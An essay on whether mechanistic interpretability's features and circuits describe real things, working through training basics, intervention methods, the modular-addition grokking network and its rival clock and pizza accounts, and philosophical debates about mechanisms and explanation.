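# Are mechanistic explanations of trained neural networks about real things? Explanation, realism and designer intent

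## Trained networks and the question of what is inside them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many small arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern these steps, adjusting them until the outputs are good. The people who ran the procedure then have a working system whose method they do not know. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method by finding the network's internal parts and how they interact, and they describe what they find as features, circuits and algorithms. Do these words name things that exist inside the network, or are they a convenient way of talking? And does it matter that no designer intended the parts?

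### How training works

A network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function (a common one replaces any negative sum with zero). The result is the unit's activation. Units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Activations change with every input to the network, while the weights stay fixed after training.

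Take a network with one input, one middle unit, one output and so two weights. The designer wants the output 3 when the input is 1, and the weights start at 1 and 2. The middle unit's activation is 1 × 1 = 1 and the output is 1 × 2 = 2, which is too low. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

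new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, the slopes are −2 for the first weight and −1 for the second. With η at 0.1, the weights become 1.2 and 2.1, and the output rises to 2.52. The next step brings it to 2.81. After six steps it is within 0.01 of the target, and the weights settle near 1.37 and 2.20.

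If the same training starts from weights of 2 and 1, it ends near 2.20 and 1.37. The output is again 3, but the middle unit's activation is 2.20 instead of the earlier 1.37. Any two positive weights whose product is 3 would give the same output. The designer chose the target, the error measure and the learning rate, but nobody chose the middle unit's activation.

The division of labour between designers and training is the same in large networks, which have billions of weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what defines such a system: an architecture (the layout of units and layers), a body of data, a task in the form of an objective that measures performance, and a learning rule, which includes the random starting weights. Designers set these, but they do not set the final values of the weights, so they do not set the procedure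 that the network follows from input to output. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that its models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

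Anyone with a trained network's file can read its weights exactly, and researchers can record every activation and gradient. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that the obstacle to understanding networks is complexity, not opacity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, see this as a reversal of the usual scientific predicament, because the measurements are exact and the experiments repeat perfectly, yet understanding still does not follow. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that writing out a whole language model as a single mathematical function would describe it completely but explain nothing about why it behaves as it does in a particular case. Researchers still don't know how the network is organised, meaning which of its billions of numbers work together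 and what they do.

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the usual vocabulary for this in 1982, when he distinguished three levels at which one can analyse any system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the conditions a solution must meet. A cash register's problem is addition, which is why the order of the items makes no difference to the bill. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents information and which steps it takes. The register might, for instance, represent numbers as decimal digits and add them by carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as wheels or transistors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) observes that people explicitly define a language model's training objective, which gives the computational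 level a firm starting point, but that nobody defines the model's algorithms in advance.

Writers disagree about where circuits belong in this scheme. Ku and colleagues place them at the implementation level, with individual neurons. Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve implementation for the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, about which people already know essentially everything. The classification matters because finding a circuit reveals the algorithm if the circuit is the algorithm, but leaves open which algorithm is running if the circuit is a piece of hardware. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which also sorts interpretability research by Marr's levels, describes the explanations so far as partial and limited to processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

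### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a variable that researchers say a network computes and uses, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one task. Millière and Buckner describe a well-known example, the induction head, which is an attention head, a component that moves information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it matches the second "cat" to the first and makes "sat", the word that followed the first "cat", more likely as the next word.

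To establish that a component does such a thing, researchers intervene, which means they change one part of the system from outside and observe what else changes. Watching the component is not enough. If a unit's activation goes up whenever the text is French, the unit carries information about French, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word.

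The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher disables a part and sees what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists reason the same way from brain lesions. But a unit in an artificial network often carries several kinds of information at once. Removing such a unit disturbs more than the task under study, so the result is weaker evidence of what the unit does than it seems.

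Activation patching copies the activity of one part of a network from one run into another. The researcher first gives a language model "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin", and repeats that run with a single component's activation replaced by the stored one from the France run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component affects the answer. It takes more patches with other sentences to find out whether the component carries information about the country, the capital, or something that merely goes along with both in this pair of sentences.

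These tests are the last step in reverse engineering a network. Sharkey and colleagues describe the steps as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. If a test fails, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the researcher may have divided the network into the wrong parts.

### Three departures from designer intent

Designer intent is what the makers of a system meant the whole system to do and what, if anything, they meant each part to do. A true account of what is inside the system can differ from that intent in three ways.

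A network may do what its makers wanted in a way they never had in mind. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape, others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and a small network that uses Fourier transforms to do addition on a clock face. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes part of how a language model adds 36 and 59. One feature is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5, much like an entry in a multiplication table. Someone who checked only the outputs would count all of these as successes. The method matters when the object appears without the usual cue. For example, a classifier that relies on fingers may fail to identify a fish that is still in the water.

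Sometimes a trained network behaves in a way that nobody wanted. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them. The habit then grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it.

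So a network can follow its training objective faithfully and still depart from what its makers intended. Ku and colleagues give an older example. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in the text it had learned to predict. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by comparing outputs and reward scores, without having to examine the network's internal parts. Its account explains how the model acquired the habit, but not which parts of the model produce it.

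The last kind of departure concerns parts that designers did name. In a concept bottleneck model, designers train each unit in a middle layer to stand for a concept they have chosen, and the final answer must be computed from those units. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built one for handwritten digits with two such units, "is 4" and "is 5", and used images that contained no fours or fives. The correct value of both units was always "no", which doesn't help to decide whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the outputs of these two units classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The units output degrees of confidence, which vary with how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5, so the two numbers preserve a good deal of information about the image's general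 shape.

Whether this is a defect is open to dispute. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some of the surplus information is benign, since designers' lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a unit that encoded only the concept it is labelled with would make the model less accurate. That may well be right, but the label is still an incomplete description of what the unit does.

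A larger example is the mixture-of-experts model, in which designers split a layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The name suggests that one expert might handle medicine and another law. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate activations into distinct entries. For each expert, they took the twenty features that best predict when the router picks it, and they sorted these features by meaning into about fifty clusters. An average expert's twenty features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. Random assignment would give about 16.6, and by their reckoning a single coherent specialism would give 1. That last standard is strict, because a field as wide as medicine might itself spread over several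 clusters, but both averages are still closer to the random figure than to 1. Designers may be partly responsible, because they commonly add a training term that spreads the work evenly, which pushes text on a single topic out across many experts.

The name "expert" is partly accurate, though. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six models and identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most in each domain of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. The specialised neurons are concentrated in certain experts, and the router favours those experts for the matching domain. But the same experts also serve other domains, so the boundaries of specialisation are not the ones the designers drew.

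Even a part of a network that people designed by hand can stay in use after their explanation of why it works has failed. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. Many people still say it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", the drift in each layer's inputs as earlier layers change, but the evidence indicates that this is at best a secondary reason.

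### Four questions, and two attitudes to the answers

Suppose researchers announce that a language model has a feature for "this text is in French" and a circuit that uses this feature to make French words more likely in the output. They are making four claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a behaviour. Every trained network has one in a trivial sense, since its multiplications produce its output. The interesting claim is that some organisation exists between the single multiplication and the whole network. Such organisation need not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a model may instead have memorised certain answers, or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

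Even if there is a mechanism, the given description of it may be wrong, since a rival account might group the same units differently and predict the same French sentences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the term "universality hypothesis" for the idea that similar features and circuits are present across tasks and models, and treats it as still unproven. A French circuit could be real even if it occurred in only one network.

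Researchers can locate a part of a network exactly and still be wrong about what it represents. The supposed French feature might respond to accented letters, in which case Portuguese would activate it too. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion here to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a component inside the model and for the property of the input that the component represents. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content.

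One can be a realist or an instrumentalist about explanations of trained networks. Realism here is the view that a successful explanation describes parts that exist whether or not anyone describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides the general position into three commitments: the world that science investigates exists independently of minds, scientific claims about it are literally true or false, and the best theories amount to knowledge of it, including the aspects nobody can observe. Instrumentalism treats an explanation as a tool for prediction and control and makes no further claim that the things it mentions exist. An instrumentalist can therefore use the French feature to steer a model's output without being committed to the feature's existence.

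Philosophers developed these positions for things like protons, which nobody can see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers must posit and then discover. The parallel is imperfect, because researchers can read every activation. A realist about features holds that certain combinations of activations belong together because of how the network works, and would do so even if nobody had looked.

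The two philosophical papers disagree about how much to demand of mechanistic explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic interpretability to give "ontic" explanations, which cite real entities, and hold that a model has a single ideal explanation that the researcher's account should match. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a proposed set of parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, and they see no reason to count lower-level mechanisms as more real than higher-level ones.

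## A worked case: how a small network learned to add

The dispute over whether a network has one true decomposition is easier to judge with a network that has been analysed almost completely. The standard example is from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to add modulo 113. In modular addition, as on a clock, the count returns to zero when it reaches the modulus, so 100 + 20 modulo 113 is 7.

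The network had one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 neurons, and it scored each of the 113 possible answers. Each number entered as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 6 follows 5. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They wanted correct sums but didn't specify a method. A network could meet the training objective by memorising the training pairs, and for a while this one did.

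### Addition as rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network's first step turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point at angle wa on a circle. It does the same for b. The attention and neuron layers then combine the two points by means of two school identities:

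cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For every candidate answer c, the last step rotates back by c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score for c is therefore highest when c equals a + b modulo 113.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. With k = 1, one step round the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

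cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

This is also the point for the number 2, because nine steps round a seven-step circle end in the same place as two steps. Rotating back by each candidate gives these scores:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(9−c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

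The answer is 2, by a comfortable margin. With 113 numbers on the circle, the margins shrink. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If the network adds the two scores, the right answer has a total score of 2 and the wrong one 0.008, so using several frequencies at once helps.

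### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights of the first step. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were sizeable, and the later parts of the network made significant use of just five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sixth is clearly present in the weights but does very little, so inferring a mechanism from weights alone can mislead. A weighted sum of cosines at the other five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency.

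The ablations test whether the network depends on this structure by measuring its loss on test pairs. The loss is near zero when the network assigns almost all the probability to the right answer, and about 4.73 when it spreads the probability evenly across all 113 answers.

| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
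| Keep only the ten matching directions (a sine and a cosine each) in the neuron layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions from the neuron layer | 5.27 |

The improvements in the middle rows are too small to matter in practice, but they indicate that everything outside the five frequencies was on balance slight noise. With the ten directions removed, the network performs worse than random guessing.

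Four more networks, identical except for their random starting weights, also used the procedure, but with three or four frequencies each, and different ones (40, 44 and 53 in one case). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how frequencies are selected in a simpler network without attention. Each neuron's random starting weights contain several frequencies. During training, the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, until it is the only one left. The frequencies a network uses therefore depend largely on its random starting weights.

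### How the structure formed

The network got every training pair right early on, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

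For thousands of epochs, the network shows no outward change. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the finished network to examine its inner workings during that period. They measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies (restricted loss), and how well it did on the training pairs without those frequencies (excluded loss).

Up to epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell together with training loss, so the network was memorising and the five frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on those frequencies for the training pairs, although neither training loss nor test loss moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution disappeared and test loss dropped. The likely cause is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Rotation needs less total weight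 than memorising thousands of pairs, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, these networks did not grok.

This is good evidence that the frequencies were more than a convenient summary of the finished network's answers, because they explain a change that the answers did not yet show. But the researchers had to know the final frequencies before they could track them, and they could not say in advance when the jump would come, which limits the method as a forecasting tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

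The same review describes a better test of prediction. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. From this account they predicted two effects, which they then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised loses the ability again. In "semi-grokking", the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy. These results support the existence of two competing circuits, but they are weaker evidence that the generalising circuit uses trigonometry, because any generalising procedure that needed smaller weights would produce the same effects.

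### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some use a different procedure. They called the rotation method the clock. It requires the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), which attention is well suited to do because an attention head multiplies one signal by another. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it no longer varied with the input, they found the other procedure, which they called the pizza.

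The pizza also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. The midpoint falls inside the circle, and the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line gives away the answer. In the modulo 7 example, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies 0.90 of the way from the centre to the rim. The numbers 0 and 2 also sum to 2, and their midpoint is on the same line, on the other side of the centre and 0.62 of the way out. For 3 and 6 it is only 0.22 of the way out. To find the line a network needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can supply. The resulting score is approximately

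|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so the pizza's scores for different answers are closer together when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. The second factor is the clock's score.

Zhong and colleagues measured that difference by reducing the fixed-attention network to one of its circles at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, while the network with normal attention got every sum right with three. When they varied the strength of attention gradually, they found a fairly sharp boundary between clock and pizza, which shifted with the width of the network. A designer who adjusts attention strength or width can therefore change the procedure without intending to or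 seeing any difference in accuracy.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed their test for a circular arrangement of the numbers, and some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may still have used circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless counts the circle as a robust regularity across seven studies of modular addition.

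Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the signals reaching each group just after attention. In a clock, all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. In both networks the pairs filled a disc instead, as expected of a pizza. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

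This is strong evidence against the clock as a description of the middle step, but the two networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues used a measure that runs from 0, where the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between the two inputs, to 1, where that distance has no effect. The measure was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. These measurements alone do not establish whether the networks use different algorithms or differ only in the details of one algorithm.

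The revision also applies to the original network. Nanda and colleagues had described its neurons with products of sines and cosines, whereas later researchers found that first-layer neurons receive plain sums, such as cos(wa) + cos(wb). Part of the disagreement may arise because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, while the later researchers fitted their inputs. All sides still accept that these networks start with the circle and end with scores that peak at a + b, but they disagree about how the networks get from one to the other.

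### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members. One member changes nothing when combined with another, every member can be undone by some member, and bracketing a longer combination differently doesn't change the result. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

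*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation account to such groups. A matrix can represent each member, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. On this account, the network turns its inputs into matrices, multiplies them and converts the product back into an answer. Rotation on a circle is the special case for modular addition. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied the same task but found that the network's neurons respond to whole sets of reorderings, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4, and that the network rules out answers set by set.

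Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both papers had found something true of individual neurons, but that neither explained how the neurons together produce the answer. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. For reorderings of five objects, the most common matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix shuffles these vectors among themselves. For four objects, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron works with one pair of vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

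Their account explains why neurons follow the matrices and why they respond in the same way to certain sets of reorderings. The reorderings in each set all send a vector to the same place. The account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, which the matrix account did not. The rarer kind needs ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

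They tested the account by using it to prove minimum accuracies for the networks. A program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It does this by building an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes, then bounding how far the real network can deviate from it. If the explanation is false, the guarantee is still valid but weak. Trying every input also gives a guarantee, but requires no understanding of the network, so a good explanation should let the program prove an accuracy close to the true one in less time.

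Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-object group. Trying all inputs took 2.20 seconds per network and established 100% accuracy. A check based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half were found not to fit the explanation, for example because some of the pairs of vectors were missing. A check based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

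That zero does not refute the coset account, because the test requires translating an informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues allow that their translation may have been too pessimistic. Their other finding, about the interventions that the coset paper had used to support its account, is more troubling. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction. An explanation can evidently pass a reasonable set of interventions and still be wrong about the network.

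### One algorithm behind the variants?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the competing accounts describe different versions of one algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us break a large modular sum into smaller ones. To find a sum modulo 91, we can find it modulo 7 and modulo 13, then look for the only number from 0 to 90 that fits both remainders. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer is 10.

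A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, so the networks would have to use an approximate method. On McCracken and colleagues' account, each neuron responds to answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Answers that are close at one frequency are far apart at another, so when the network adds up the scores, only the right answer has scored highly at every frequency. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. Their formula implies that for modulus 113, four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other answer by more than a tenth of its score. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues examined used between three and five frequencies.

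The agreement is impressive, but the account achieves its breadth by leaving out how a particular network multiplies, averages or otherwise combines its inputs. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. They also do not know why adding a trainable first step or another layer reduces the number of frequencies a network learns to a handful. Without either addition, a network with a single hidden layer learns every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113.

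It is also unsettled why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find a procedure just because that procedure can do the task. He and colleagues have an answer for the networks they study, but *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a single neuron trained on this task need not settle on one frequency.

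### Beyond the small network

The description does carry over to some networks that nobody had examined when researchers worked it out. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a model trained on a larger task that included addition, and found that one of the model's neurons almost perfectly matched a formula derived in 2023 for a network that only adds. If the explanation merely summarised one network's behaviour, there would be no reason to expect it to fit a neuron in another.

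Large models are harder to explain in this way. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for a network that solves one task with one circuit, and they warn that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a theory of deep learning, still call present understanding "primitive". Even addition may work differently in large models, since the table-like feature that a language model uses for 36 + 59 is not obviously circular.

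## Mechanistic explanation and its claim to describe real things

The researchers who disagreed about how small networks add all assumed that there was a fact about how the networks do it. Philosophers of biology have tried to explain what that assumption means for cells and brains, which, like trained networks, were not built from a plan.

### What counts as a mechanism

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* also gives Stuart Glennan's definition, on which a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour and produces it through the interaction of its parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation: A Mechanist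 Alternative*, describe a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. These definitions differ more in wording than in content. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, reports a rough consensus that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon.

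A standard example is the nerve cell, which releases signalling chemicals at one end when it receives them at the other. The chemicals bind to channels in the cell's membrane, the channels open, and sodium rushes in. This changes the local voltage, which opens the neighbouring channels, and so on down the cell. At the far end, calcium enters and small sacs release the cell's own chemicals. The account of the addition network has the same form. Its entities are the sine and cosine signals at a handful of frequencies, its activities are the steps that combine them, and the layers set the order of those steps. The network takes two number labels as input and produces 113 scores.

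This view of explanation replaced an older one, which held that explaining an event meant deriving it from general laws. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, recalls why the older view failed. One can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. If somebody asks why a person who took opium fell asleep, the true generalisation "opium makes people sleep" only restates what needs explaining. A mechanistic explanation would describe how the drug's chemistry acts on the body.

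Mechanisms were once thought of as machines, like a pocket watch whose maker gave each gear its job. According to Hochstein, the "new mechanists" dropped most of that picture. In this newer view, natural mechanisms are never completely inactive, their parts may be spread out and have unclear boundaries, and we can call something a mechanism without believing that it is supposed to do anything. Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the word "function", whose connection with purpose is disputed, but they offer their definition for mechanisms "as found in nature".

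### Causes and interventions

The activities in a mechanism have to be causes, but it is easy to describe a sequence that only looks causal. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines that the nerve cell's membrane trembles whenever the chemicals bind, with no further effect. A model that went from chemicals to trembling to calcium would predict the cell's output perfectly and still be a bad explanation. The addition network's sixth frequency, which the network barely uses, is a similar case.

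Many mechanists rely on James Woodward's interventionist account to tell the difference. On this account, as Millière and Buckner (2025) state it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. The relation has a direction. A fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle, but moving the needle by hand does not change the pressure. Damping the membrane's tremor would likewise leave the cell's output unchanged.

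Millière and Buckner describe an experiment on the language model BERT that comes close to Woodward's ideal. In the sentence "The doctor that the nurses admire is tired", the verb "is" has to agree with "doctor", but a reader who thought it belonged to the clause about the nurses would expect "are". In 2021 Ravfogel and colleagues found the directions in BERT's activations that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. They then changed only that information at the position of a hidden verb, marking the verb as inside or outside the clause. If BERT uses the information as English grammar requires, marking the verb as inside should produce more agreement errors, and marking it as outside should produce fewer. The results fitted this pattern, which is good evidence that BERT uses the information.

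Even so, we can know that X causes Y without knowing how. Hochstein reports Lauren Ross's distinction between mechanisms and pathways. A biologist who traces a pathway shows what is connected to what, and deliberately leaves out how each link works. Much of what researchers call circuits would be pathways by this standard. Patching a component can show that it carries information from one word to another without showing what it computes.

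### Testing one attention head

Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour. Franklin-Hall gives its two conditions:

- (A) intervening to change the part can change the behaviour of the whole;
- (B) intervening to change the behaviour of the whole can change the behaviour of the part.

Condition (A) excludes side effects that don't contribute to the behaviour, such as the trembling membrane, while condition (B) excludes background support. Stopping someone's heart would stop them from recalling a list of words, but getting them to recall words barely changes the heart, so the heart is not part of the mechanism of recall. Since nobody can change the behaviour of a whole directly, Franklin-Hall reads the change in (B) as a change to the inputs that start the behaviour. Together, the conditions pick out parts on the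 causal route from input to output.

Suppose the part is a suspected induction head and the behaviour is the continuation of repeated text. The test could go as follows.

1. Choose the input. "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" will do, but a string of nonsense words with a repeat in it is better, because the model can't have memorised how it continues.
2. For (A), disable the head. The word that followed the first "cat" should become less likely.
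3. Also for (A), leave the head intact but replace its activation with one stored from a run on a different repeated text. The prediction should shift towards the word that the head would have promoted in the other text.
4. For (B), remove the repetition by ending the text with "The dog". The head should stop attending to "sat".

A head that behaves this way at every step passes the test. Designers set the head's boundary, because heads are part of the architecture, but they did not give this head its job. Neither fact changes how the test works.

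It runs into difficulty in several cases. Millière and Buckner note that many attention heads can be disabled with little visible effect on performance. If two heads both find the earlier "cat" and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so each fails (A) even though the network needs at least one of them. Woodward's requirement to hold everything else fixed helps if the second head becomes active only when the first is disabled, since the researcher can hold the second at its original activation. If both are always active, the researcher has to disable them together, and then the pair passes (A) rather than either head individually.

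Condition (B) is also very easy to meet in a network. Nearly every head meets it, because nearly every activation changes when the input does. Most heads probably also shift the output probabilities slightly, which is enough for (A) as written. In practice, researchers set a threshold for how large an effect must be, and Craver's conditions do not include one.

Franklin-Hall's own, more fundamental objection is that the test accepts arbitrary divisions as parts. If we divide the nerve cell into four equal lengths, changing the state of a quarter changes what the cell releases, and exposing the cell to the chemicals changes the state of each quarter, so these "quarter-neurons" pass the test. Yet no biologist would accept an explanation in which the first quarter changes the second, the second the third, and the third the fourth. The same problem arises in a network, where a part made of half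 the induction head and half an unrelated head would also pass.

Craver also requires that several independent methods detect a real part, that researchers can manipulate it to affect other things, that it exists under normal conditions, and that its properties are stable. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons meet all of these requirements, even on a stricter version of the last one, where the relevant properties must stay stable wherever the behaviour of the whole does. Requiring the most stable parts available would exclude quarter-neurons, but it would also exclude cell membranes and leave only the basic constituents of physics. In a network, it would leave only the individual multiplications, which everyone already knows about. So mutual manipulability can rule out parts that do nothing, but it can't show that a head, or anything else, is the right unit.

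### Does the mechanism explain, or does the scientist?

Wesley Salmon and Craver defend the ontic conception of explanation. On this view, what explains a car crash is the severed brake line and the drunk driver, whatever anyone says or writes about them. Craver wrote in 2007 that explanations in this sense "are facts, not representations". William Bechtel and Cory Wright defend the epistemic conception, on which an explanation is a representation that answers somebody's question and gives them understanding. Bechtel objects that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". Explanations can be good or bad, but it makes no sense to call a brake line a bad explanation.

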